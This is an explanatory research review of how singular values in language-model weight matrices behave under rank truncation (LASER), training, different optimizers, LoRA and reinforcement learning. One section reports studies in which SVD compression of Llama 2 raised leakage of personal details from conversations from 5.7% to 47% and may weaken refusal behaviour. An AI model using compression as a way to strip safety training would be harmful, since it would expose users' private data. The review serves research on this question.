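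However, the gain may not depend on removing singular values specifically. Setting the smallest individual weights to zero in GPT-J's late MLP layers improved CounterFact accuracy similarly. Even removing an entire layer could be better than keeping its matrix at full rank, though not as good as truncating the matrix.

### Does the search exaggerate the gain?

The reported accuracies come from data that the search didn't use, so picking the best of 500 options doesn't directly inflate them. The comparison still favors LASER, because the unmodified model gets no benefit from the labeled examples. One could use the same examples to choose a better prompt, or to correct a model that outputs "true" too often.

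This matters most for tasks with two possible answers. On Epistemic Reasoning, RoBERTa and GPT-J both start at 37.1%, which suggests that both give the same answer to every question. Always giving the other answer would score 62.9%. Llama 2 rises to 63.4%, barely above that, so its gain could mostly reflect a change in which answer it prefers. There is a similar sign on TruthfulQA, where RoBERTa scores 56.2% with or without LASER and Llama 2 rises to the same score.

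LASER also worsened the log loss in 6 of the 24 combinations of model and dataset, meaning that the model assigned lower probability to the correct answers on average. This happened even for GPT-J on Bios Gender, where accuracy rose by 27 points. GPT-J's perplexity on general text rose from 4.8 to as much as 5.0. The best layer for GPT-J ranged from 7 to 27 depending on the dataset, so LASER produces a separate model for each task rather than a single model that knows more overall.

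### Replacing the search

Sreeram, Maalouf and colleagues (2025), in *Compress to Impress*, avoid most of the search by using gradients. If G is the gradient of the loss with respect to W, then the gradient with respect to one singular value is

∂L/∂σᵢ = uᵢᵀGvᵢ

so 100 examples are enough to estimate how a small change in each singular value would affect the loss. They score each matrix by the gradients of its 20 smallest singular values and try truncation only on the top few matrices. Their stated rule treats a negative gradient as a reason to remove a term. Under the usual convention, it would mean that enlarging the term reduces the loss, so the scores may work mainly by finding matrices that strongly affect the task.

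They also cut each matrix into blocks of rows and truncate each block separately. For GPT-J, the full method was 52 times faster than LASER and had a slightly higher average gain, 9.2 points instead of 8.2. But the higher average gain comes entirely from Epistemic Reasoning, where accuracy rose from 37.1% to 62.2%, close to the score from always giving the same answer. Without that dataset, the average gains are 6.9 points for the new method and 9.2 for LASER. A version without blocks lost all of LASER's gain on FEVER and Bios Profession. Using so few examples to choose what to truncate is therefore fast but not very reliable.

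### Generic words in the feed-forward layers

*Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* (Chen, Bruna and Bietti, 2024) explains LASER's effect by proposing that feed-forward layers learn which words commonly follow the current one, while attention layers use the rest of the text. Given "Madrid is located in," the language model Pythia-1B assigns "the" a probability of 50% and "Spain" 8%. Applying LASER lowers "the" to 3% and raises "Spain" to 30%.

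They reproduced this in a two-layer transformer. Each training sequence contains a trigger token several times, followed each time by either an answer token or, with probability 0.5, a fixed noise token. The answer stays the same within a sequence but differs between sequences. The sequence ends with the trigger, and the model predicts the next token. Predicting the answer requires context from earlier triggers, whereas predicting the noise token, which corresponds to "the", requires no context.

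The trained model predicted the noise token about half the time, as it should. When Chen and colleagues removed the second feed-forward layer, the model gave the correct answer with a probability of about 98%. The second attention layer had learned to attend to earlier answers and ignore the noise.

The reason lies in the first steps of training. Every sequence ends with the same trigger, so the feed-forward layer always receives the same input there and quickly learns to associate it with the noise token. Untrained attention averages over the whole sequence, which dilutes the trigger's signal. In a simplified model with N ordinary tokens, Chen and colleagues prove that the number of sequences needed to learn the noise grows only with the logarithm of N for the feed-forward layer, but roughly in proportion to N for the value matrix. Once the feed-forward layer predicts the noise, the attention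 layer's next update favors positions where the correct answer follows the trigger.

This explains why removing a feed-forward layer can help, but not why its small singular values should store generic words. Chen and colleagues address that question only for a model without feed-forward layers, where a single matrix has to store both the answers and the noise. Suppose there are two possible inputs. For the first, the matrix gives the correct answer a score of 3, the other answer −5.15 and the noise token 2.15. For the second, the two answers' scores are swapped. After softmax, the correct answer has a probability of 70% and noise has 30%. The matrix has singular values of 8.15 and 3.73. The term with the larger singular value contains the difference between the two inputs' scores, and the term with the smaller one contains what they share, including the high score for noise. Deleting the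 smaller term changes the scores for the first input to 4.08, −4.08 and 0, so the probability of noise drops to 1.7%.

By their theorem, longer training strengthens this effect. It's unclear how well the theorem applies to real MLP matrices, which are the ones LASER mostly truncates. In GPT-2, the first singular vector often reflects token frequency, so information about generic words isn't confined to the small singular values.

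Pythia-1B learns in the predicted order. It predicts "the" in such sentences after about 10 training steps and learns the specific answers much later. On the indirect-object task, applying LASER to the model after 14,000 training steps raised the ratio of the correct name's probability to that of "the" from 2.3 to 12.3.

### Better knowledge or a better format?

A continuation that starts with "the" can still lead to the right answer. The full Pythia-1B model goes on to write "Madrid is located in the north of Spain," and Chen and colleagues note that the prompt "Madrid is located in the country of" gets "Spain" without any truncation. On CounterFact, GPT-J had to give the answer as its next token, so "the" counted as an error even if the answer would have followed. Llama 2 could write up to 10 tokens, and it gained only 2 points. Some of GPT-J's improvement is probably a change in how it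 phrases answers, though this comparison is weak evidence because RoBERTa also had just one token and gained 2 points.

Results on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, also fit this explanation. The table shows the percentage-point change in accuracy with LASER for different numbers of solved examples in the prompt.

| Model | 1 example | 2 examples | 4 examples | 8 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
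| Phi-3 | +10.1 | +2.2 | −1.2 | −0.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.4 | +0.7 | −1.7 | −2.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | +1.0 | +0.9 | −0.8 | −2.7 |

LASER helped only when there were few examples in the prompt. Each model scored highest with its original weights and four or eight examples, so for these models adding examples works better than truncation.

### Deleting one tenth of the spectrum at a time

Staats and colleagues measured how removing singular values affects performance on general text rather than on particular questions. They sorted each matrix's singular values by size into ten equal groups, then deleted one group from all Pythia matrices of one type, such as every query matrix. Deleting the largest tenth raised perplexity sharply for every type. In query, key and value matrices, deleting groups of smaller values had less effect. But in the MLP matrices, deleting the smallest tenth did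 more harm than deleting groups from the middle.

This is compatible with LASER, which truncates one carefully chosen matrix and makes predictions of ordinary text slightly worse. Staats and colleagues truncated every block without looking for a favorable one. The MLP result also fits their earlier evidence of learned structure in the small singular values of MLP matrices.

As with lazy training, a drop in performance doesn't prove that the deleted part stored knowledge. In another experiment, Staats and colleagues trained an image classifier while keeping its first two layers at their random initial weights. When they deleted singular values making up 80% of their sum in each of those two layers, accuracy fell from 46% to chance. The same deletion lowered a normally trained network's accuracy only from 53.5% to 50%. The later layers had come to depend on the details of the frozen layers'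 random weights, even though the frozen layers had learned nothing.

### Deleting the largest values

Shihab, Akhter and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Tail Interventions in Decoder-Only Language Models*, used better controls to study the largest singular values, which they call the "tail", rather than the smallest. They deleted the top 1% of each matrix's nonzero singular terms in a group of middle and late layers. This is only two terms in an attention head with 128 dimensions. The table shows the effect on Llama-3.1-8B.

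| Matrices edited | Drop on GSM8K (points) | Drop on BIG-Bench Hard (points) | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query and key | 25.1 | 15.2 | 0.10 |
| Value and output | 14.7 | 8.8 | 0.08 |
| MLP | 17.2 | 16.9 | 0.14 |
| All of these | 32.4 | 24.9 | 0.22 |
| Random control | 2.6 | 1.7 | 0.05 |

Across four models and five reasoning benchmarks, deleting the top terms always did more damage than the average of five random controls with matching spectra, and the difference was statistically significant in 18 of 20 cases. The edited models attended less to relevant tokens and more often assigned a value to the wrong person or object.

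Perplexity hardly changed even when the model lost nearly half its GSM8K score. So a small rise in perplexity, like the one LASER causes, is poor evidence that truncation preserved a model's other abilities.

Shihab and colleagues also deleted small singular values. They saw a slight improvement only when they scaled up the remaining singular values to compensate, so they don't attribute the improvement to the deletion. This suggests that deleting small singular values doesn't usually improve reasoning by itself, though the experiment isn't a replication of LASER because they didn't search for the best matrix for each task.

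### Before and after fine-tuning

Staats and colleagues propose that small singular values matter mainly after a model has been fine-tuned, or trained further on a specific task. They fine-tuned BERT on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. When they deleted the smallest tenth of the singular values before fine-tuning, accuracy stayed within the normal variation between runs. When they deleted the smallest tenth after fine-tuning, accuracy fell sharply. Deleting the largest tenth was harmful in either order.

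They use this to reconcile LASER with a 2022 compression study by Hsu and colleagues, who fine-tuned before truncating and found small singular values important. But the order of the steps affects more than what the small values store, because fine-tuning after truncation also lets the model repair the damage, which isn't possible when truncation comes last. Briefly fine-tuning the model again after truncation would help separate the two explanations.

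The GSM8K results also count against a simple version of the proposal. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has had extensive fine-tuning, yet LASER changed its accuracy about as much as it changed the base model's. But LASER's edits were more selective than deleting a tenth of every matrix.

### Compression and the alignment question

Staats and colleagues infer from the BERT experiment that truncating a model after alignment training, such as training to refuse harmful requests, could undo that training, but they didn't test this. The question matters more for compression than for LASER, because LASER shrinks very little of the model. Truncating one MLP matrix of GPT-J to 1% of its rank removes only about 1% of the model's parameters.

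Compression methods truncate many matrices and try to preserve the original predictions. *FermiGrad-SVD* (2025) uses gradient descent to choose the ranks of all layers together for a target model size. *GRASP* (2025) uses the same singular-value gradients as Sreeram and colleagues, but to compress redundant layers. *Low-Rank Tensor Approximation of Weights in Large Language Models* (2026) extends LASER to larger arrays of weights and presents the method as both compression and denoising. Abbasi and colleagues advise users to check compressed models for bias and safety, since a model that stays accurate on standard tests can still be biased or unsafe.

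*Decomposed Trust* (Asante, Chowdhury and Li, 2025) is the closest test of the alignment concern. The researchers compressed Llama 2 13B with three SVD-based methods and asked it to reveal personal details, such as phone numbers, from earlier in a conversation. The original model revealed them 5.7% of the time, compared with 47% after plain truncation that kept 70% of the sum of the singular values. The truncated model's moral judgments were also less accurate, but it reproduced fewer email addresses from its training data. It did so 0.1% of the time, down from either 1.9% or 4.0% (the paper's tables give different figures for the original model). Heavy truncation can thus erase rare memorized text, even though LASER made some rare facts easier to recall.

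Asante and colleagues argue that compression removes part of the direction a model uses to refuse requests, but their figures only partly support this. When the prompt included examples of refusing, the truncated model refused almost exactly as often as the original (49% of the time), but its leakage still rose from 3% to 24%. Something other than fewer refusals must explain that increase.

They also compressed only base models, which have had no alignment training to undo. Without examples in the prompt, the original model refused 2.4% of the time. A direct test would be to truncate a chat model and compare its refusals of harmful requests with those of a copy from which random directions of equal strength were deleted instead. Shihab and colleagues ran a similar experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but they deleted its largest singular values and measured the drop in its GSM8K score, from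 79.1% to 55.6%, rather than its refusals.

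## How do the singular values change as a network trains?

A newly initialized weight matrix has no outlying singular values, but after training it often has a few that are far larger than the rest. These appear because gradient descent strengthens some directions much sooner than others. For one simple kind of network, researchers can calculate exactly when each singular value grows.

### Why strong directions come first

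*Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) studies deep linear networks, which multiply their input by several weight matrices in a row with no nonlinearity in between. With two matrices, the output is W₂W₁x. A single matrix could compute the same output, but its training would proceed differently.

Suppose the inputs are uncorrelated and vary equally in all directions. The network then learns only from the matrix of correlations between inputs and desired outputs. The SVD of this matrix gives a set of modes, each with an input direction, an output direction and a strength s. Suppose also that the weights already line up with these directions, so that each mode has its own weight a in the first layer and b in the second. The network's current strength for the mode is u = ab, which is a singular value of W₂W₁, and its error is (s − ab)²/2.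 In suitable units of time, gradient descent changes the two weights at the rates

da/dt = b(s − ab) and db/dt = a(s − ab)

If a and b start out equal, they stay equal, and the product rule gives

du/dt = 2u(s − u)

Growth is slow at first because each weight's gradient contains the other weight as a factor, and both are small. It then speeds up, and levels off as u approaches s. A mode that starts at u₀ reaches s/2 at time ln(s/u₀ − 1)/(2s). The table shows this time for three modes that start at 0.001.

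| Strength s | 10% learned | 50% learned | 90% learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.76 | 1.04 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 1.35 | 1.90 | 2.45 |
| 1 | 2.35 | 3.45 | 4.55 |

Each mode starts to grow noticeably about when the previous one is nearly complete, so the loss falls in steps with plateaus between them. If training stopped at time 1.35, W₂W₁ would be close to a matrix of rank one. With a single matrix, the loss would not fall in steps, because the growth equation would be du/dt = s − u and every mode would be half learned at about time 0.69, whatever its strength.

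In simulations, networks that started from small random weights followed these curves fairly well, although their weights didn't line up with the modes at first. A nonlinear network did too, but Saxe and colleagues warn that this probably depends on the task.

### Unequal growth in larger networks

Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, tracked singular values in an image classifier, an image generator, a speech recognizer and a 12-layer language model. In all four, the largest singular values grew disproportionately, and the effective rank of nearly every matrix fell during training. (This measure uses the entropy of the singular values, as Garbers and Oh's does, but without the final exponential.)

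The linear theory predicts this pattern but may not explain it. The theory assumes that the output directions of one layer match the input directions of the next. Yunis compared the singular vectors of neighboring layers and found only a weak match. Some alignment appeared among the top directions early in training, then mostly faded.

The larger singular values also mattered more to the networks' performance. Deleting the smaller half from every matrix except the last left the loss close to that of the full model, while deleting the larger half did not. This test is fairly rough, though. Staats and colleagues found that deleting only the smallest tenth of the singular values from Pythia's MLP matrices measurably harmed the model.

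Yunis also examined public training checkpoints of Pythia models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The singular values of an MLP matrix in the seventh layer again grew unequally, but shrank later in training. A smaller proportion of them became large in the 2.8-billion-parameter model than in the 410-million-parameter model. Weight decay could cause the shrinkage, but the checkpoints alone can't confirm this.

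The top singular vectors reached their final directions earlier than the others. To see what this means for separate training runs, Yunis copied a partly trained network and trained each copy on the same data in a different order. Copies made after a short initial phase ended up sharing several top singular vectors, and averaging their weights gave a network that still worked well. Copies made earlier shared fewer top vectors, and averaging their weights raised the loss.

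Stronger weight decay lowered the effective rank further in all four kinds of network, until the weights collapsed toward zero at the highest settings. Weight decay alone shrinks all of a matrix's singular values by the same proportion, so the effective rank falls only because the gradient keeps increasing the singular values for directions that reduce the loss, while the others shrink.

The singular values also depend on what the network has to learn. When Yunis trained small fully connected networks on CIFAR-10, the middle layers had a higher effective rank with random labels than with correct ones. This fits Staats and colleagues' finding that memorized labels depended on intermediate singular values.

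### Rank and grokking

Grokking is a sudden improvement on new examples long after a network has fit its training examples. Yunis reproduced it in a one-layer transformer learning modular addition and in a 12-layer network trained on 2,000 MNIST digits. In both networks, the effective rank of the weights dropped at the same time as the error on new examples.

In further runs on the addition task without weight decay, the transformer neither grokked nor became low-rank when trained on 30% of the possible examples. When trained on 90%, it generalized early and its weights were low-rank from early in training. Low rank therefore accompanied generalization even when weight decay couldn't have caused it. This is partly expected for modular addition, because Nanda and colleagues had already shown that the transformer's solution uses a low-rank set of Fourier components. The MNIST result is more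 informative, since nobody has a comparable description of that network's solution.

The timing doesn't show that falling rank causes generalization. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, tested a related idea with the spectrum of the activations. In all 10 of their runs, the spectrum's normalized entropy fell below about 0.61 before the model generalized, on average 1,020 steps earlier. Mixing the activations to keep the entropy high delayed grokking by about 5,000 steps, or about 8,300 steps when they also held the size of the weights to its usual course.

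This is evidence that concentrated activations help, although the mixing may also have slowed learning in other ways. Concentrated activations can't be sufficient for grokking, because Truong and colleagues saw the same fall in fully connected networks that never grokked. Truong and colleagues also cite work on the weights themselves, in which DeMoss and colleagues induced grokking by penalizing the entropy of the singular values. Other researchers have instead tracked the tail exponent through grokking.

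### How noise pushes singular values apart

Training estimates each gradient from a small random batch of examples, so every update contains noise. *Stochastic weight matrix dynamics during learning and Dyson Brownian motion* (Aarts, Lucini and Park, 2024) showed that this noise makes singular values repel one another.

A 2 × 2 matrix shows why. The matrix with rows (1.01, 0) and (0, 1) has singular values 0.01 apart. Adding 0.01 to both zeros widens the gap to 0.022, and so does subtracting 0.01 from both. Positive and negative noise therefore don't cancel out. With singular values of 3 and 1, the same change widens the gap by only 0.0001, so the repulsion is strong only between singular values that are close together.

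Physicists call this kind of motion Dyson Brownian motion. Olsen, Fatehmanesh and colleagues (2025), in *From SGD to Spectra*, derived an equation for each singular value of a matrix with m rows and n columns, where m is at least n. With a correction explained below, the change in a short time dt is

dσₖ = −η(uₖᵀGvₖ)dt + ηD[(m − n)/σₖ + Σⱼ 2σₖ/(σₖ² − σⱼ²)]dt + √(2ηD) dβₖ

Here η is the learning rate, G is the gradient of the loss, and D is the strength of the noise. The sum covers all the other singular values.

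| Term | Effect on σₖ |
|---|---|
| −η(uₖᵀGvₖ) | Moves it in the direction that lowers the loss |
| (m − n)/σₖ | Pushes it away from zero, unless the matrix is square |
| 2σₖ/(σₖ² − σⱼ²) | Pushes it away from σⱼ, more strongly when the two are close |
| √(2ηD) dβₖ | Adds a random kick |

The published equation includes only half of this repulsion. Its noise terms are also wrong, as the case of a matrix with one column shows. Such a matrix has one singular value, σ, which is the length of the column. Noise increases σ at an average rate of ηD(m − 1)/σ, but the published formula gives ηDm/(2σ).

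The derivation also assumes that the noise is equally strong in every direction, which Olsen and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. *Phase diagram and eigenvalue dynamics of stochastic gradient descent* (2025) gives a version for multilayer networks in which the noise can differ by direction.

Training noise increases with the learning rate and decreases with the batch size. Aarts and colleagues show that once training reaches a steady state, the distribution of the singular values depends only on the learning rate divided by the batch size. They tested this on restricted Boltzmann machines, small networks that learn a probability distribution, training 7,500 networks at each setting on a target with several pairs of equal eigenvalues. Repulsion kept the two learned values in each pair apart, and the average gap grew with the square root of the ratio, so a batch one sixteenth the size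 would make the gap four times as wide. A small difference between two singular values may therefore come from training noise rather than from any difference in the data.

### The predicted bulk and tail

In *Dyson Brownian motion and random matrix dynamics of weight matrices during learning*, Aarts, Hajizadeh and colleagues (2024) looked for these effects in a transformer with only 210,000 parameters. Its attention key matrices started with Marchenko–Pastur spectra. By the end of training, 15% to 25% of the spectrum had moved into a tail outside the fitted bulk. The bulk's fitted variance had risen from 1/3 to nearly 1 in some layers, so training had changed the bulk too. The gaps between singular values still followed the Wigner surmise, as they did in the image classifiers that Thamm and colleagues tested.

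Olsen and colleagues go further and predict the shape of the final spectrum. They replace the repulsion with an average pull toward a typical size, which gives a density proportional to

σ^((m − n + 1)/2) · exp(−cσ²)

for some positive constant c. They describe this as a bulk with a power-law tail, but the exponential makes the tail very thin. For a square matrix with c = 1, doubling σ from 3 to 6 lowers the density by a factor of almost 400 billion, compared with a factor of 8 for a power law with exponent 3. The formula therefore can't explain heavy tails. When they fitted it to real large singular values, it matched the general shape but predicted far too few of them.

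Olsen and colleagues' equation did better at short-term forecasting. They used it with gradient information to predict the eight largest singular values of a layer in a fully connected network over 800 training batches on CIFAR-10. The forecasts reproduced the faster rise of the leading values and stayed close to all eight until about batch 300. They then drifted as a tail formed, which Olsen and colleagues attribute to noise that is stronger in some directions than in others. The gradient term alone would predict much of the early rise, so a forecast without the repulsion term would be a useful control.

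### The spectrum settles before the weights

In *The Stability of Singular Distribution*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tracked the spectra of GPT-2 models with 124 and 355 million parameters and LLaMA models with 0.5 and 2 billion. They divided each matrix's singular values by their sum, which removes the matrix's overall scale. They then measured the change in this normalized spectrum as the Frobenius norm of Σ̂ₜ₊₁ − Σ̂ₜ, where Σ̂ₜ is the normalized spectrum at step t.

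In the smaller GPT-2 model, the change in the normalized spectrum peaked at around 10⁻² during the first 1,000 steps, while the loss fell from about 10 to 4. The change then dropped to around 10⁻⁴, and the loss improved much more slowly. For comparison, the normalized spectrum of 768 equal singular values would have a norm of 0.036, so these changes would be about 28% and 0.3% of that norm. The spectra of the other three models also settled at about the time their loss stopped improving quickly. By then, the cosine similarity between the current and final spectra was close to 1, although the weights were still far from their final values.

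Part of this contrast comes from the measure. Singular values are never negative and are always sorted, so any two spectra have a fairly high cosine similarity. The similarity is 0.85 between the spectrum of a large random square matrix and one whose values are all equal, while it is about zero between the entries of two independent random matrices.

Weights can also easily move without changing the singular values. A 768 × 768 matrix has 589,824 entries but only 768 singular values, so about 99.9% of the squared length of a small random update goes into rotating the singular vectors. *Spectrally Targeted Muon* (2026) proposes measuring this share for real updates, which would show how much of later training is rotation.

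Zhang and colleagues explain the settling with a simplified one-layer transformer. They prove that the changes in its normalized spectrum eventually fall below a bound proportional to the learning rate divided by the size of the weights. As the weights grow, an update of the same size changes their proportions less. A spectrum can therefore settle because the weights have grown or the learning rate has fallen, even if the model is still learning.

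A steadier spectrum does not necessarily mean a better model. Cutting the learning rate lowered both the spectral change and the loss, but a LLaMA model trained with weight decay had a less steady spectrum than one trained without it and ended with a lower loss. If the spectrum settles after 1,000 steps of a 20,000-step run, that can help identify the end of the fast phase, but it is a poor guide to progress during the remaining 95% of training.

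These results seem to conflict with the long declines in effective rank that Yunis found, because effective rank depends only on the normalized spectrum. The models and training lengths differed, and cosine similarity is also not very sensitive to changes in small singular values. For a matrix with one singular value of 10 and ninety-nine of 1, halving the small ones lowers the effective rank (in its exponential form) from 88 to 72, but the cosine similarity between the old and new spectra is still 0.95. Slow changes of this kind could continue after the spectrum appears to have settled.

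### How the optimizer changes the order and the rank

Most of these language models were trained with Adam or its variant AdamW, which rescale the update to each weight separately. Muon, a newer optimizer, treats the update as a matrix. It keeps the singular vectors of the averaged gradient but makes the singular values roughly equal, so directions in which the gradient is weak get steps about as large as those in which it is strong.

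In a deep linear network, this removes the sequence that Saxe and colleagues described. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) summarizes a proof that an idealized Muon learns all modes at once and finishes the weak ones first, because a mode of strength s takes time proportional to √s. If the weights a and b both grow from near zero at a rate of 1, their product u = ab grows as t², so modes with strengths 4, 2 and 1 finish at times 2, 1.41 and 1.

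That analysis leaves out batch noise. *From Parallel to Sequential* (2026) shows that in deep linear matrix factorization, small batches make Muon learn modes in sequence again. When noise is stronger than the gradient along some direction, Muon amplifies both when it equalizes the singular values, and many steps point the wrong way. Average progress then depends on the gradient's strength, so strong modes progress faster.

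In practice, Muon usually produces more even spectra than Adam:

- *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) found this in feed-forward layers from the start of training, averaged over 10 random seeds.
- *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) found higher stable rank in query, key and value weights throughout the pretraining of a NanoChat language model.
- *How the Optimizer Shapes Learned Solutions in Equivariant Neural Networks* (2026) found higher stable and effective rank at most layers of three networks that classify 3D shapes.

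*Muonᵖ* (2026) provides more direct evidence that the treatment of singular values causes the difference. It modifies Muon by raising the singular values of the update to a fractional power, which preserves some of the difference between strong and weak directions. Effective rank fell slowly with ordinary Muon and much more sharply with the modified version.

Muon also complicates the link between low rank and good performance. In Zhang and colleagues' GPT-2 experiments, it reached a lower loss than Adam, and its normalized spectrum changed about one tenth as much per step after settling. If Muon also kept the rank higher there, as it did in the other studies, the better model had the higher rank. Effective rank is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which optimizer was used. The more even spectrum may have drawbacks that don't appear in the training loss. *To Use or not to Use Muon*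 raises the concern that a model that learns strong and weak patterns together may rely more on spurious ones.

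## What does fine-tuning change in the spectrum?

Fine-tuning starts from a trained matrix W₀ and ends with W = W₀ + ΔW. Researchers can study the spectrum of W or of ΔW, and the two can give opposite impressions of how much changed.

For example, let W₀ have rows (10, 0) and (0, 5), and suppose fine-tuning changes the zero in the top row to 0.5. The singular values barely change, from 10 and 5 in W₀ to 10.02 and 4.99 in W, and the singular vectors rotate by only about 4 degrees on the input side and 2 on the output side. But ΔW has one nonzero singular value, 0.5, with input direction (0, 1) and output direction (1, 0), which shows that fine-tuning made the second input affect the first output.

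### New singular vectors after low-rank fine-tuning

Full fine-tuning updates every weight. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) trains fewer parameters by freezing the pretrained weights W₀ and learning the update ΔW as a scaled product BA, where B has r columns and A has r rows. ΔW therefore has rank at most r, and r is often between 8 and 256.

*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) compares the two methods on RoBERTa, fine-tuned for six classification tasks, and on Llama models fine-tuned for math, code or following instructions. It looks for "intruder dimensions," singular vectors of the fine-tuned W that are among those with the ten largest singular values and have low cosine similarity to every singular vector of the pretrained W₀. A vector can have low similarity to each singular vector of W₀ even though together they span the whole space. In 4,096 dimensions,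 a vector spread evenly over all of them has a cosine similarity of only 0.016 to each.

LoRA created intruder dimensions in RoBERTa at ranks up to 16 and in LLaMA2-7B at ranks up to 256. Full fine-tuning almost never created them, and neither did LoRA at rank 2,048 when trained on math.

Models with more intruders also tended to forget more. In RoBERTa, forgetting was measured as a higher loss on text like the model's pretraining data. Across RoBERTa runs with different learning rates, the rank correlation between the number of intruders and this loss was 0.971. In LLaMA2-7B, the correlation was 0.59. The number of intruders was not significantly related to accuracy on the new task.

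To test whether intruders cause forgetting, Shuttleworth and colleagues weakened the strongest one in each matrix. In LLaMA2-7B, fine-tuned on math at rank 256, reducing these intruders' singular values to 30% of their size undid a third of the forgetting and lowered test accuracy by only 0.1%. Weakening original singular vectors of similar strength made forgetting worse. Intruders therefore cause some of the forgetting, though most of it remained in this case.

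### How strong an update must be to create an intruder

Low rank alone doesn't create an intruder. Like a signal in a noisy matrix, the update must exceed a threshold strength to produce an outlier. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, apply Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi's theory of that threshold to the measured spectrum of a trained layer. If W₀ has p singular values σᵢ, and c is its shorter side divided by its longer side, they calculate

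φ(z) = (1/p) Σᵢ z/(z² − σᵢ²) and D(z) = φ(z)[cφ(z) + (1 − c)/z]

An update should create an intruder if its largest singular value exceeds the threshold 1/√D(z), where z is slightly above the largest singular value of W₀. This assumes that the update's directions are unrelated to those of W₀.

Xie and Alanwar scaled 18 trained LoRA updates up and down and recorded the scale at which the first intruder appeared in each layer. The formula predicted this threshold to within a factor of two for 82% of layers. Assigning every layer the median measured threshold for its update does equally well (83%), but that requires measuring the thresholds first, whereas the formula needs only W₀ and the strength of the update. The trained updates usually created intruders at somewhat smaller scales than predicted.

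The threshold helps explain why full fine-tuning creates so few intruders. In Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, full fine-tuning spread the change over several hundred directions, and the strongest relevant direction typically reached less than 1% of the threshold. LoRA puts a comparable change into at most r directions.

The share of layers with intruders also depends on the model and the learning rate. With the same settings at rank 256, LoRA created intruders in 91% of Mistral-7B's layers and in none of OLMo-2's. Halving the learning rate for Mistral reduced the share to 27%. It also cut the rise in perplexity on general text from 4.71 to 1.12 without lowering accuracy on math problems.

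Studies disagree about whether LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning. Shuttleworth and colleagues found that LoRA forgot less on single tasks, except at high learning rates. When they trained RoBERTa on six tasks in a row, merging each update into the weights before the next task, LoRA forgot more. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports the opposite for RoBERTa, with 1.7% forgetting for LoRA and 24.2% for full fine-tuning. That study adapted only the query and value matrices, at rank 8. Its LoRA models also had lower average accuracy at the end, 59.3% compared with 64.8%, so they may have forgotten less partly because they had learned less.

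### Domain adaptation mostly turns the singular vectors

*Diffract* (Borodin, Krylova and colleagues, 2026) continued the pretraining of OLMo 2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on 10 to 50 billion tokens of math, instructions, code or general text. The singular values hardly changed. The adapted models performed just as well when the researchers restored the original singular values and kept the new singular vectors, so what the models learned was in the vectors.

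The singular vectors that changed most during fine-tuning had singular values in narrow peaks of the spectrum. Borodin and colleagues suggest that these peaks help a model adapt. But singular values in a peak are close together, so a small update may only have mixed their vectors. Comparing the subspace spanned by each peak's vectors before and after fine-tuning would show whether the update did more than mix them.

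Deleting the smallest half of ΔW's singular values didn't measurably lower the 7B model's accuracy on math problems, and neither did deleting 70% in the 13B model. In the 1B model, deleting 30% lowered accuracy by about a tenth. These results don't show that ΔW is close to low-rank, since even in a random square matrix, the smallest half of the singular values accounts for only about 11% of the squared norm.

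### Does reinforcement learning avoid the principal directions?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on its own answers to problems that a program can check, such as math questions. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains it to reproduce given answers. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that RLVR learns "off the principals," or away from the strongest singular directions of W₀. The paper compares published Qwen models before and after each kind of training. These include a 14B model that other researchers had trained separately with SFT and RLVR, with similar math performance. RLVR left the singular values nearly unchanged and barely rotated the top singular subspaces, while SFT changed both much more.

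Zhu and colleagues also looked at individual weights, defining "principal weights" as the largest entries of a low-rank approximation of W₀. RLVR changed these less often than chance would predict. Rounding could explain part of this result, because the models store weights in a 16-bit format in which a large weight needs a larger change before its stored value moves. Zhu and colleagues agree that rounding exaggerates the pattern but argue that it isn't the cause.

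A bigger problem is the size of the updates. No singular value can change by more than the largest singular value of the update ΔW, so any small enough update barely changes the spectrum. *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026) measured an average update norm of about 0.03 for reinforcement learning and 7.4 for SFT.

Several of the same researchers later controlled for the size of the updates. *ISO* (Zhu, Cong and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of each update goes into changing singular values, relative to a random update of the same size. For a 1.5B model, the ratio was between 1.02 and 1.35 for RLVR, depending on the type of matrix, and between 89 and 1,364 for the preceding SFT stage. RLVR thus has no strong tendency to protect the spectrum. Its updates mostly rotate singular vectors, as small random updates do, while SFT changes singular values far more than random updates of the same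 size would.

The spectral changes from RLVR contribute little to its performance gains. Restoring the original singular values after training preserved most of the gains, while putting the new singular values into the original matrix didn't produce comparable gains. A 4B model trained with its singular values held fixed reached the accuracy of ordinary training in 260 updates instead of 400.

The difference between supervised and reinforcement learning doesn't fully explain why SFT changes the spectrum more than RLVR does. Borodin and colleagues used ordinary next-token prediction, and their spectra also stayed almost unchanged. They started at the final learning rate of pretraining and lowered it to zero, so small steps may explain the stability in both cases.

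Averages over a training run can also hide what individual updates do. *GCPO* (2026) found that individual RLVR updates sometimes overlap strongly with the principal subspace, often shortly before accuracy on held-out problems falls. Deliberately increasing the overlap lowered accuracy, and larger increases lowered it further.

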